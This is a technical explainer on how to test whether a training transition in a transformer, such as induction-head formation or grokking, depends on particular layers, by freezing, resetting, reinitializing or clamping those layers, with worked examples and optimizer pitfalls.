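# Testing where a training transition happens in a transformer by freezing, resetting or reinitializing its layers

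## What does it mean to say that a transition happens in particular layers?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each training step slightly adjusts the numbers in every layer. The network usually improves gradually, but occasionally its error barely changes for thousands of steps and then drops, or a new ability appears within a short stretch of training. A *transition* is a change like these, abrupt compared with the training before and after it.

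Researchers who want to know where in the network a transition takes place often measure each layer separately during training. The measurements tend to single out a few layers, which can easily lead researchers to a *localization*, the claim that the transition happens in those layers or that those layers drive it. Saying that a transition happens in layer 5 may mean only that layer 5 changes a great deal during the transition, which measurements can support. Saying that layer 5 drives the transition is a stronger claim. It means that without the change in layer 5, the transition would fail, come later or take place somewhere else. Supporting this claim requires an experiment that interferes with training, by holding layer 5 fixed or undoing what it has learned.

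### Training and the parts of a transformer

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the network predicts its training data. For a language model it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight slightly the other way:

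θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ is all the weights, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Training repeats this step many thousands of times on successive batches of data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular step. Most transformers train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight before the step, so a layer's weights may change little even when its gradient is large.

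Inside a transformer each token is a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. If X is the table of these vectors, with one row per token, a layer in the now usual design computes

X′ = X + Attention(Norm(X)), and then X″ = X′ + MLP(Norm(X′)),

where Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. Because every part of the layer only adds to what came in, the running sum carries the output of early layers to all later ones. This running sum is the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix.

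Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with a query matrix Q, a key matrix K, a value matrix V and an output matrix O. For an input Z, a head computes

softmax((ZQ)(ZK)ᵀ / √d) · ZV · O,

where d is the length of a query vector. The product of one token's query and another token's key gives a score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and a mask hides the tokens that come later in the text. The head then averages the value vectors in those proportions, and the output matrix maps the result into the residual stream. A head "attends" to the tokens that receive the largest proportions.

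### Induction heads and grokking

The best-known transition in language models is the formation of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Anna Petrov" has appeared once and "Anna" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Petrov". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output makes that token more likely (copying).

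A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to the vector at "Petrov" the information that the previous token was "Anna". At the second "Anna", the query of an induction head in a later layer matches the key at "Petrov", which carries this information, so the head attends to "Petrov" and copies it. A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because a head computes each attention score from the two tokens concerned, and the vector at "Petrov" holds no information about the previous token until a head in an earlier layer adds it.

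To follow the change during training, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The difference measures how much a model gains from a longer context. It was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until roughly 2.5 billion training tokens, rose to about 0.4 nats by roughly 5 billion, and stayed there. Induction heads formed during this rise, and the training loss has a visible bump over the same period. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

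Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described it on small datasets generated by an algorithm. In a typical task, addition modulo 97, the network trains on some of the sums and must predict the rest. It soon gets every training example right while its answers on the held-out sums remain near chance. Test accuracy stays almost flat through the long delay, as *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) notes, and then climbs to 100%. The training loss barely reflects this change because it is already low.

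Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that a one-layer transformer learns to do modular addition using a discrete Fourier transform. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) recounts how they divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a one-layer model, asking where the transition happens means asking about the attention heads, the MLP and the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors).

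### How a layer comes to be flagged

The layer gradient norm is the length of the part of the gradient that belongs to one layer. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the gradient entries for the weights of layer l, then

‖gₗ‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …).

A layer's gradient norm measures how steeply the loss slopes when only that layer's weights change. Curvature measures how fast that slope changes. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, and a layer's Hessian block, Hₗ, contains the entries for which both weights are in that layer. Researchers usually summarize the block with two numbers, its largest eigenvalue and its trace. The largest eigenvalue, λmax(Hₗ), is the largest value of uᵀHₗu over all vectors u of length one, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The trace, tr(Hₗ), is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the sum of all the eigenvalues.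 For a layer with two weights and a block with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the eigenvalues are 4 and 2, so λmax is 4 and the trace is 6.

A layer with ten million weights has a Hessian block with a hundred trillion entries, too many to write out in full. The block's largest eigenvalue and trace can both be estimated using only products of the Hessian with a vector. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) explains how to compute these products with two rounds of differentiation. Power iteration estimates the largest eigenvalue by starting with a random vector u, then repeatedly multiplying it by the block Hₗ and rescaling it to length one. The vector turns toward the direction of strongest curvature, and uᵀHₗu approaches the eigenvalue. Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace by averaging vᵀHₗv over many vectors v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. In the small example,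 v = (1, 1) gives 8 and v = (1, −1) gives 4, which average to the trace, 6.

These estimates take little enough compute to repeat during training. *Taming Curvature* (2026) computed the exact Hessian of a four-layer transformer and found that, apart from a few spikes, the most sharply curved direction typically turned by less than 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) between measurements. The previous estimate is therefore a good starting vector, and a handful of power-iteration steps can be enough to update it. This warm start presumably helps least at the spikes.

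Now suppose that a four-layer model leaves a plateau at step 10,000, and that the measurements come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Layer | Gradient norm, step 8,000 | Gradient norm, step 10,000 | Growth | Hessian trace, step 8,000 | Hessian trace, step 10,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5× | 40 | 60 | 1.5× |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6× | 20 | 160 | 8× |
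| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2× | 90 | 180 | 2× |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2× | 300 | 330 | 1.1× |

Ranking the layers by growth singles out layer 2, while ranking them by raw size singles out layer 4. Layer 4 also had the largest values during the plateau, so its size is little help in explaining why the plateau ended.

Real curves are less tidy. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the Hessian trace of each head in a two-layer model during training, using 50 random vectors per estimate. The curves for several heads had noisy plateaus instead of peaks. The curve for one of the two induction heads had two peaks, and the researchers could not tell whether the second was a real event, the end of a plateau or an artifact of the noise.

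### Why a flag is not a cause

Even without noise, a flagged layer may only be responding to a change elsewhere, because the gradient of one layer depends on the weights of the others. For example, consider a model with two weights, in which the first layer multiplies its input by a and the second by b. The loss is L = ½(1 − ab)², so training pushes the product ab toward 1. The gradient on b is −a(1 − ab), and the curvature in b is a². At a = b = 0.1, each weight has a gradient of size 0.099 and a curvature of 0.01. If a rises to 0.5 while b stays the same, the gradient on b grows in size to 0.475 and its curvature rises 25-fold to 0.25, while the gradient on a falls to 0.095 and its curvature stays at 0.01. Both measurements flag the second layer, although only the first layer's weight changed.

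Induction heads have a similar structure. Until a previous-token head exists, the head that matches and copies has little to match, so moving its weights toward that behavior would barely reduce the loss. In the models of Wang and colleagues, previous-token heads developed in the stage just before the induction heads. A sudden increase in the upper layer's gradient could therefore result from changes in the lower layer. More generally, a layer's curvature also depends on other layers. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) splits each Hessian block into two terms. One passes the curvature of the loss through the derivatives of the network, and the other contains the gradient of the loss itself. Changes in other layers can alter both terms.

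A layer close to the loss may also receive larger gradients because of its position, though this depends on the design. The original transformer, known as Post-LN, normalizes after each addition to the residual stream. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that its gradients at initialization grow toward the output. For the design described above, Pre-LN, they found roughly equal gradients at every depth. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, instead measured smaller gradients in the deeper layers of a Pre-LN model with 130 million weights, and a derivation in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) suggests the same pattern. A rule that picks the layer with the largest gradient would therefore favor the last layers of a Post-LN model, and perhaps the first layers of a Pre-LN model, before either model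 had learned anything.

Comparing each layer with its own earlier values, as the growth columns do, removes much of this bias but not all of it, because the profile across depth can drift during training without any transition. In *Peri-LN* (2025), uneven gradients appear at initialization in Pre-LN models and in the final stage of training in Post-LN models.

Layers can also differ only in the scale of their weights. An attention score depends on the product of query and key, so multiplying the query matrix Q by a number c and dividing the key matrix K by c doesn't change the network's output. *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming* (2026) uses this symmetry in a proof. The rescaling divides the gradient on Q by c and its curvature by c², and multiplies those on K by the same factors. If c = 10 and each matrix starts with a gradient norm of 0.5 and a Hessian trace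 of 20, Q ends up with a gradient norm of 0.05 and a trace of 0.2, and K with a gradient norm of 5 and a trace of 2,000. The sum of the traces rises from 40 to about 2,000, even though the layer still computes the same function.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) pointed out that rescaling the weights can arbitrarily change the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian without changing the function. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) added that the same objection applies to gradients. The problem is especially awkward for transformers because attention has many symmetries, meaning changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that ordinary sharpness measures fail for transformers as a result.

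A milder version of the scale problem arises in ordinary training, without deliberate rescaling. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) that the Hessian's eigenvalues vary dramatically from block to block. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that the average curvature per weight in GPT-2 and LLaMA models was highest in the normalization weights, followed by the value and output matrices, the MLP, the query and key matrices, and the embedding. It explains these differences partly by the fact that, in a product of several factors, the gradient on each factor is inversely proportional to its size. The order emerged within the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps and persisted, but layers as wholes showed no clear trend with depth. A comparison between a query matrix in one layer and a normalization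 weight in another therefore mostly reflects the kind of weight.

A signal that reliably accompanies a transition may not cause it. For example, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that curvature also rose moderately in runs that never generalized. The overall size of the weights correlates with grokking, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes two opposed explanations that both fit this correlation. In one, the weights must first reach a range of sizes that permits generalization. In the other, the network first finds an efficient circuit that generalizes, and weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero, can then shrink the weights without reducing accuracy.

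More measurements of the same run may not settle which layers a transition depends on, because they only show what happened while every layer was free to learn. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own observations, which they consider less convincing than changing one thing and measuring the effect on the other. An intervention tests whether the transition would still have happened, at the same step and in the same part of the network, if a particular layer had been unable to change or had lost what it had learned.

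In the two-weight model, the answer depends on when one intervenes. If a is held at 0.1 from the start and the gradient steps are small, the product ab takes more than fifty times as long to reach 0.8 as it does with both weights free. If a is held only once it has reached 0.5, with b still at 0.1, the rest of the climb takes a little over three times as long, and neither slowdown can be inferred from the flag on b.

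## What do freezing, resetting and reinitializing a layer do to training?

In the two-weight model, freezing a weight means leaving it out of the update. Freezing part of a transformer takes more care. The optimizer can move weights that receive no gradient, and gradient clipping and the learning-rate schedule link every layer to the others. An experiment meant to disable one layer can easily change how fast the others learn, which may itself shift the transition.

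### Freezing a layer

A frozen layer still computes its output from its input at every step, so its output changes as earlier layers learn to write different vectors into the residual stream. An attention head with fixed weights may therefore begin to attend to different tokens. In the two-weight model, holding b at 0.1 doesn't prevent a perfect fit, because a can grow to 10.

Gradients still pass back through a frozen layer, so unfrozen layers below it keep learning. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that PyTorch computes a gradient for an operation's output if any of its inputs requires one. The backward computation stops at the frozen layer only if everything below it, including the embedding, is frozen too.

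Setting a layer's gradients to zero is not enough to freeze it under AdamW. For each weight θ, AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients (the first moment, or momentum) and a running average v of their squares (the second moment). PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* gives the update at step t as

θ ← θ − ηλθ
m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε), with m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ).

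Here λ is the strength of weight decay, ε is a tiny constant, and β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999. When g is zero, the first line still shrinks the weight, and the last line still moves it until m has decayed. If the gradient was steady before the freeze, the leftover momentum moves the weight about as far as nine ordinary steps. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) describes the same problem in neurons that have stopped receiving gradients, and calls it stale momentum.

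Weight decay does more damage because it continues at every step. At PyTorch's default settings (η = 0.001, λ = 0.01), a supposedly frozen weight loses about 10% of its size in 10,000 steps. With λ = 1, which some grokking experiments use, it keeps only 37% of its size after 1,000 steps. This would gradually shrink the layer's weights toward zero, which would confound the results of these experiments because weight size is already a rival explanation for the transition.

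PyTorch's optimizers take a step when a gradient is zero but skip the weight when the gradient is None, meaning absent, according to PyTorch's documentation. A correct freeze therefore looks like this:

```
at every training step after the freeze:
    compute the loss and all gradients
    clip the gradients
    set the gradients of the frozen layer to None    # not to zero
    take the optimizer step
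```

A single attention head needs a different method, because the heads of a layer usually share four large matrices. In a model with vectors of length 512 and eight heads, each head owns 64 columns of the query, key and value matrices and 64 rows of the output matrix. (PyTorch stores these matrices transposed, which swaps rows and columns.) An optimizer can't skip part of a matrix, so the experimenter masks the update:

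```
for W in (Q, K, V, O):
    old[W] = copy of W
take the optimizer step
for W in (Q, K, V, O):
    W = old[W] + mask[W] * (W - old[W])    # mask is 0 on the head's slice, 1 elsewhere
```

Masking a head's gradients doesn't fully freeze it, because momentum and weight decay can still change its weights. In models where several heads share keys and values, freezing one head also partly freezes the others that share them.

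The normalization step before each part of a layer usually has learned weights, called gains, which multiply each coordinate of the input. Doubling all the gains before an attention block doubles its queries and keys, so every attention score becomes four times as large even though the weight matrices Q and K haven't changed. Freezing a layer should therefore include freezing its gains. Freezing the gains for a single head also restricts the other heads, because they read the same normalized input.

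Many models also use one table as both the embedding and the output layer that scores the next token. Freezing this tied embedding freezes the output layer too. To test the two layers separately, the experimenter has to give each its own copy of the table and do the same in the control run.

### A frozen random layer is still a usable function

A layer frozen before it has learned anything still computes a fixed random function, and the other layers can learn to use it. Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, tested how well they do this in machine translation. He chose what to freeze by type of component, without measuring gradients or curvature, and compared final scores instead of timing a transition.

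The main model had 213 million weights and learned to translate Turkish into English from one million sentence pairs. Bogoychev froze one or two of three groups of weights (the tied embeddings, all the attention and all the MLPs) at their random initial values and trained the rest. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Frozen at random initial values | BLEU | Epochs of training |
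|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3 | 19 |
| Embeddings | 22.6 | 26 |
| Attention | 22.3 | 23 |
| MLPs | 23.2 | 26 |
| Embeddings and MLPs | 21.5 | 36 |
| Embeddings and attention | 20.8 | 37 |
| Attention and MLPs | 4.4 | 25 |

Freezing any one component lowered performance by at most two points. Training either attention or the MLPs could largely make up for leaving the other random, but training only the embeddings could not make up for leaving both random.

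To check whether the trained parts were using the random ones, Bogoychev replaced the frozen random attention matrices with diagonal ones that mostly copy their input. The score fell from 22.3 to 19.4, so the random mixing had been useful. The same replacement in the MLPs made little difference (23.2 against 22.9), perhaps because the residual stream carries information past them.

This ability to compensate depended on model size and task. In a much narrower version of the model, with 18 million weights, freezing the attention lowered BLEU from 22.9 to 16.2. In a language model with 38 million weights, freezing the attention raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 37.4 to 47.5, a loss increase of 0.24 nats. Freezing the embeddings raised perplexity to 118.4, a loss increase of 1.15 nats. The embeddings were tied to the output layer, so freezing them also froze the output layer,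 which may have contributed as much to the larger increase as freezing the input did.

Freezing a layer after some training can do more harm than freezing it at the start. When Bogoychev trained the whole translation model for two epochs and then froze the attention, it reached 20.5 BLEU and needed 71 epochs, compared with 22.3 BLEU and 23 epochs when the attention stayed random throughout. Freezing after seven epochs gave 22.2 BLEU. He had expected early training to help. He reports no spread across random seeds, so the smaller differences in these experiments could be noise, but the drop of nearly two points and the tripling of training time are less likely to be.

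### What a freeze removes from a training step

For a small step, the change in the loss is roughly a sum with one term per layer:

L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ) ≈ g₁·Δθ₁ + g₂·Δθ₂ + … + g_N·Δθ_N,

where gₗ is the gradient for layer l and Δθₗ is the change in its weights. Freezing layer l sets Δθₗ to zero and removes gₗ·Δθₗ. With plain gradient descent this term is −η‖gₗ‖². In the invented four-layer example at step 10,000, freezing layer 2 would remove 16% of the expected fall in loss, and freezing layer 4 would remove 53%. Under Adam the shares can be quite different, because the step is no longer proportional to the gradient.

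In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this sum to divide the change in loss among the weights of image classifiers. For a ResNet (a convolutional network with a residual stream) trained on CIFAR-10 images, the first-order version overstated the total fall in loss over a full run by almost 1,200%, because the loss surface curves upward within each step. They reduced the error to below 0.3% in every setup by also measuring gradients partway through each step.

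The sum also does not predict how the other layers will respond. In the ResNet, the terms for the first and last layers each added up to a positive number over training, so these layers had raised the loss. Lan and colleagues then froze each of them separately at its initial values. Freezing the first layer stopped it from raising the loss, but the other layers, especially those nearby, lowered the loss less, and overall performance did not improve. Freezing the last layer also made its neighbors lower the loss less, but the final training loss improved across ten runs. The experiment tested layers flagged by a gradient-based measurement, but it did not involve a transformer or a transition.

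The other terms change partly because layers interact. The second-order approximation adds ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H is the full Hessian, and this term includes products of the changes in two different layers. Freezing layer l removes every product that contains Δθₗ, so it also removes any gain that requires layer l and another layer to change together. A plateau may end because of such gains.

### Why a freeze can change stability

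Freezing also changes the curvature of the remaining optimization problem, because the loss becomes a function of the free weights only. Its Hessian, H_free, is the full Hessian H without the rows and columns of the frozen weights. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) uses this smaller matrix to describe training with frozen weights.

For H_free, the maximum of uᵀHu that defines the largest eigenvalue runs only over the vectors u that are zero on every frozen weight. A maximum over fewer vectors cannot be larger, so

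λmax(H_free) ≤ λmax(H).

This is a case of Cauchy's interlacing theorem. If A is a symmetric matrix with n rows, B is what remains after deleting all but m rows and the matching columns, and the eigenvalues run from largest to smallest, then

λⱼ(A) ≥ λⱼ(B) ≥ λⱼ₊ₙ₋ₘ(A) for every j from 1 to m,

as *Unitarily invariant norms* (2026) states it. Fisk, in *A very short proof of Cauchy's interlace theorem*, proves it in two sentences. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose eigenvalues are 4 and 2, freezing one weight leaves the single number 3.

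The top eigenvalue of the Hessian limits the learning rate η. Near a minimum, gradient descent multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the error grows if η is larger than 2/λ. In the two-weight model at a = b = 1, both rows of the Hessian are (1, 1), so its largest eigenvalue is 2 and gradient descent is stable up to η = 1. If the weight a is frozen, the curvature in b is 1 and the limit rises to η = 2.

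Large models often train close to this kind of limit, called the edge of stability. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found this in most of their runs on language models with up to 787 million weights, but not after the learning rate had decayed or when batches were small. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, varied both batch size and learning rate in a model with 150 million weights. They concluded that small-batch training also happens at an edge, one set mainly by gradient noise. Freezing a layer can move a run away from either edge and prevent a loss spike, even if that layer had no special role in causing the spike.

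Adam's limit applies to a rescaled Hessian, P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where P is the diagonal matrix with entries √v + ε. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold for its top eigenvalue as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is the momentum setting. For β₁ = 0.9, the threshold is 38/η. Because P is diagonal, freezing a layer also deletes rows and columns of the rescaled Hessian, so the interlacing argument still holds.

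How much freezing a layer lowers the top eigenvalue depends on where its eigenvector lies. If the eigenvector is zero on the frozen layer, the eigenvalue does not fall. Meterez and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors of the rescaled Hessian lay largely in the output layer at batch sizes of 1 and 64. At a batch size of 1,024, the most extreme ones lay in the MLP matrices that read from the residual stream. Freezing the output layer at the smaller batch sizes, or those MLP matrices at the larger one, should therefore affect stability most. Freezing a layer cannot raise the top eigenvalue at that moment, but curvature can rise again as the other layers train.

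Interlacing also means that freezing cannot make the most negative eigenvalue more negative. Negative curvature helps a network leave a plateau, because a small displacement along a direction of negative curvature grows by a factor of about 1 + η|λ| at each step. At a = b = 0.1, the two-weight model has eigenvalues 0.99 and −0.97. Freezing either weight leaves only a curvature of +0.01, so movement away from the plateau no longer accelerates. Freezing one layer can therefore delay a transition by removing a direction of negative curvature that it shares with another layer, even if the other layer would have changed more during the transition.

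### Resetting and reinitializing

A reset or reinitialization replaces a layer's weights once. Training then continues, usually with the layer free to learn again:

```
pause training at step t
replace the weights of the layer with
    their initial values,              # reset
    or their values at step s < t,     # reset
    or a fresh random draw             # reinitialize
clear the m, v and step count of the layer
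resume training
```

Returning a layer to a checkpoint from just before the transition removes only what it has learned since then. Returning it to its initial values removes everything it has learned but keeps the random starting values that the other layers developed around. Drawing new random values removes those too. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, compared the last two methods in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. Returning a layer to its initial values did serious harm only in the first layer, whereas drawing new values for any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Their term "re-initialization" means what this report calls a reset, and "re-randomization" means drawing new values. They didn't train the network further, so their result shows the immediate damage but not whether the network could recover.

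When training continues after a layer is reset or reinitialized, the change itself disturbs the measurement. The loss jumps, every other layer receives unfamiliar inputs or gradients, and the whole network starts to adjust. The drop in loss that follows may look like a transition even if the network is only recovering from the change.

The optimizer's stored averages, m and v, also complicate a reset because they come from gradients at the old weights. If a layer's gradients were steady before the reset and become ten times as large after it, m adapts within about ten steps while v needs about a thousand. The layer's steps therefore grow to about five times their usual size within twenty steps. Setting m and v to zero does not solve this unless the step count t also restarts. The corrections 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ compensate for averages that start at zero, but late in training they are almost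 exactly 1 and have little effect. With a steady gradient, the uncorrected steps begin at about 3 times their proper size and peak at about 6.6 times after a dozen steps.

*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) addresses the same problem, which arises there when new weights are added to a network during training, by giving each new weight its own step count. PyTorch's AdamW stores one count per matrix, so deleting a whole matrix's stored state also restarts its count, but a single head has no count of its own. A similar overshoot can occur when a long freeze ends if the optimizer kept averaging zeros into v during the freeze.

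Experiments disagree on which average matters more. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) randomly skipped updates to one average at a time in a language model with 60 million weights, and found that an outdated m did far more harm than an outdated v. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) found that in a game-playing agent, clearing v alone helped considerably, clearing m alone did not, and clearing both worked best. The agent's training objective changes repeatedly, so its old averages come from an earlier objective. This seems closer to the case of a layer whose weights have just been replaced, and it favors clearing both.

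Whether the optimizer state is inherited or fresh can affect the timing an experiment is meant to measure. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) compared inherited with fresh Adam state in small networks and found that the state changed when and how much they adapted to a new condition. With inherited state, the largest differences came after 10 to 20 updates and did not necessarily last. The optimizer alone could therefore cause a delay of a few dozen steps after a reset, but a delay of thousands of steps is harder to explain this way.

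Even an edit that leaves the network's function unchanged can alter its later training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rewrote a checkpoint's weights in an equivalent form and trained for another 2,500 steps. When both models started with a fresh optimizer, the edited model ended 0.277 perplexity points worse than the unedited control. When the optimizer's stored averages were kept and transformed to match the new weights, the gap between the edited model and its control shrank to 0.058. The two controls also differed from each other, perhaps partly because the fresh-optimizer runs began a new learning-rate schedule while the others continued the old one. A control run therefore needs to handle the optimizer and schedule in the same way as the run with the intervention.

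### Effects on the rest of the network

Most large training runs clip the gradient, scaling it down to a threshold length if it is longer. PyTorch's `torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_` computes one length over all the weights it receives, so removing one layer's gradient changes the scaling of every other layer. In the four-layer example at step 10,000, the total length is 1.52. With a threshold of 1, freezing layer 2 before clipping makes the other layers' gradients 9% larger, and freezing layer 4 makes them 45% larger. A reset usually has the opposite effect, because the damaged layer's large gradient increases the total length and clipping then shrinks the other layers' gradients more.

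Adam cancels a constant scaling of the gradient, since m and √v change by the same factor, but not a scaling that varies during training, as when clipping acts mainly during spikes. The freezing pseudocode above therefore clips before discarding the frozen layer's gradient, so that this gradient still counts toward the total norm. The more common method, switching off gradient computation for the layer, leaves it out.

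The learning-rate schedule matters most for late resets. Many runs raise the learning rate briefly at the start and then lower it along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, a layer reset halfway through has half the steps left but only 18% of the learning rate summed over the run, so it may fail to relearn what it could easily have learned from the start. Restarting the schedule would give the layer a fairer chance, but it would also speed up training in all the other layers. When Meterez and colleagues branched off from checkpoints to test an approximation of the loss, they kept both the optimizer's averages and the original schedule, so that only the loss function differed.

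### Clamping activations instead of weights

Clamping sets a component's output directly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) wrote training code that can replace any intermediate value in a network at every step, and used it to study how induction heads form. A head clamped to zero contributes nothing, whereas a frozen head still contributes a fixed function of its input.

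A constant clamp also stops gradients from reaching the head's own weights and from reaching earlier layers through that head. Earlier layers still receive gradients through the residual stream and the other heads. Under AdamW, weight decay would keep shrinking the clamped head's weights, so the head might be much weaker if the clamp were later removed.

Clamping can also separate parts of a computation that freezing cannot. For example, an experimenter can fix which tokens a head attends to while its value and output matrices keep learning. Freezing the query and key matrices would not fix the attention pattern, because it would still change with the vectors from earlier layers.

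## What does it show if the transition fails, comes later, moves or stays the same?

What an intervention shows depends on which claim it tests. Saying that a transition happens in layer 5 can mean three things, and one can be true when another is false. It can mean that layer 5 must keep learning, in which case freezing it makes the transition fail or come late. It can mean that learning in layer 5 is enough, in which case the transition still comes on time when everything else is frozen. Or it can mean that the function ends up in layer 5, in which case ablating the layer (removing its output) after training removes the new ability.

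A pathway can be needed to learn a skill but not to perform it, as an experiment on rats shows. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, rewarded rats for pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Control rats mastered the task after about 19,000 attempts on average. Before training other rats, the researchers silenced roughly half of the motor-cortex neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. None of these rats had mastered the task after 30,000 attempts. Silencing the same pathway in rats that had already learned the task did not harm their performance, but silencing the neurons that run from the thalamus to the striatum destroyed the skill. Testing only trained rats would have suggested that the motor-cortex pathway played no part.

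For trained models, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines a circuit as necessary for a behavior if ablating the circuit removes the behavior, and as sufficient if the circuit alone can produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that neither property implies the other. The same is true of learning, as a small example can show.

### A delay in a network with two weights

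The example is constructed, and its numbers come from solving equations, not from training a transformer. It uses the two-weight model again, with loss L = ½(1 − ab)², and trains it by gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001, t = 1 corresponds to 1,000 steps. The weights follow

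da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived these equations for linear networks with one hidden layer. If the two weights start out equal, their product u = ab obeys du/dt = 2u(1 − u) and takes

t = ½ ln [u₁(1 − u₀) / (u₀(1 − u₁))]

to go from u₀ to u₁. From a = b = 0.1 the product starts at 0.01. It is still only 0.07 at t = 1, passes 0.5 at t = 2.30 and reaches 0.80 at t = 3. This S-shaped curve is the example's transition.

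With a frozen at 0.1, the product obeys du/dt = 0.01(1 − u) instead and reaches 0.5 at t = 100 ln(0.99/0.5) = 68.3, about thirty times as late. If a researcher had flagged a and then frozen it, this delay would support the claim that a must keep learning. It would not distinguish a from b, because freezing b also delays the transition to t = 68.3. A delay singles out a layer only if freezing other layers of similar size delays the transition less.

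When b is frozen, only a can learn. The two delays together therefore show that both weights have to learn for the transition to happen on time.

Layer curvature doesn't reveal any of this in advance. At the start, the Hessian has the rows

(0.01, −0.98) and (−0.98, 0.01).

The layer blocks, b² and a², are both 0.01. The negative curvature that lets the network leave the plateau comes from the off-diagonal entry, 2ab − 1 = −0.98, where the 1 is the target the network has to learn. The layer blocks don't depend on the target, so they would still be 0.01 if the target were 0 and there were almost nothing to learn.

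The same is true of networks with many more than two weights. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) shows that each layer's block of the Hessian in a deep linear network is also independent of the targets. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) traces all the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian to a term whose diagonal blocks are zero. A transformer layer contains several matrices that multiply one another, such as the query and key matrices, so its block can include some negative curvature. The block still excludes every entry that pairs a weight in that layer with a weight in another.

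The delay is thirtyfold partly because the example is shallow. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) notes that when all weights are exactly zero, the loss of a linear network with one hidden layer has negative curvature, while the Hessian of any deeper linear network is zero. Adding a third weight, so that L = ½(1 − abc)², and starting all three at 0.1 shrinks the Hessian's off-diagonal entries to about −0.10. The product then reaches 0.5 at t = 9.1. Freezing one weight delays this to t = 34.5, less than four times as late, and the curve keeps its S-shape because the other two weights can still grow together. The size of a delay therefore does not measure how important the frozen layer is.

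A delay could also mean that the frozen layer matters mainly through its effect on another layer. For example, holding a at 0.1 also keeps b learning slowly. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a similar problem in neuroscience. Silencing one brain region in songbirds disrupted behavior, but the disruption could be traced to an indirect effect on a downstream region. The behavior recovered once the downstream region had adjusted its activity.

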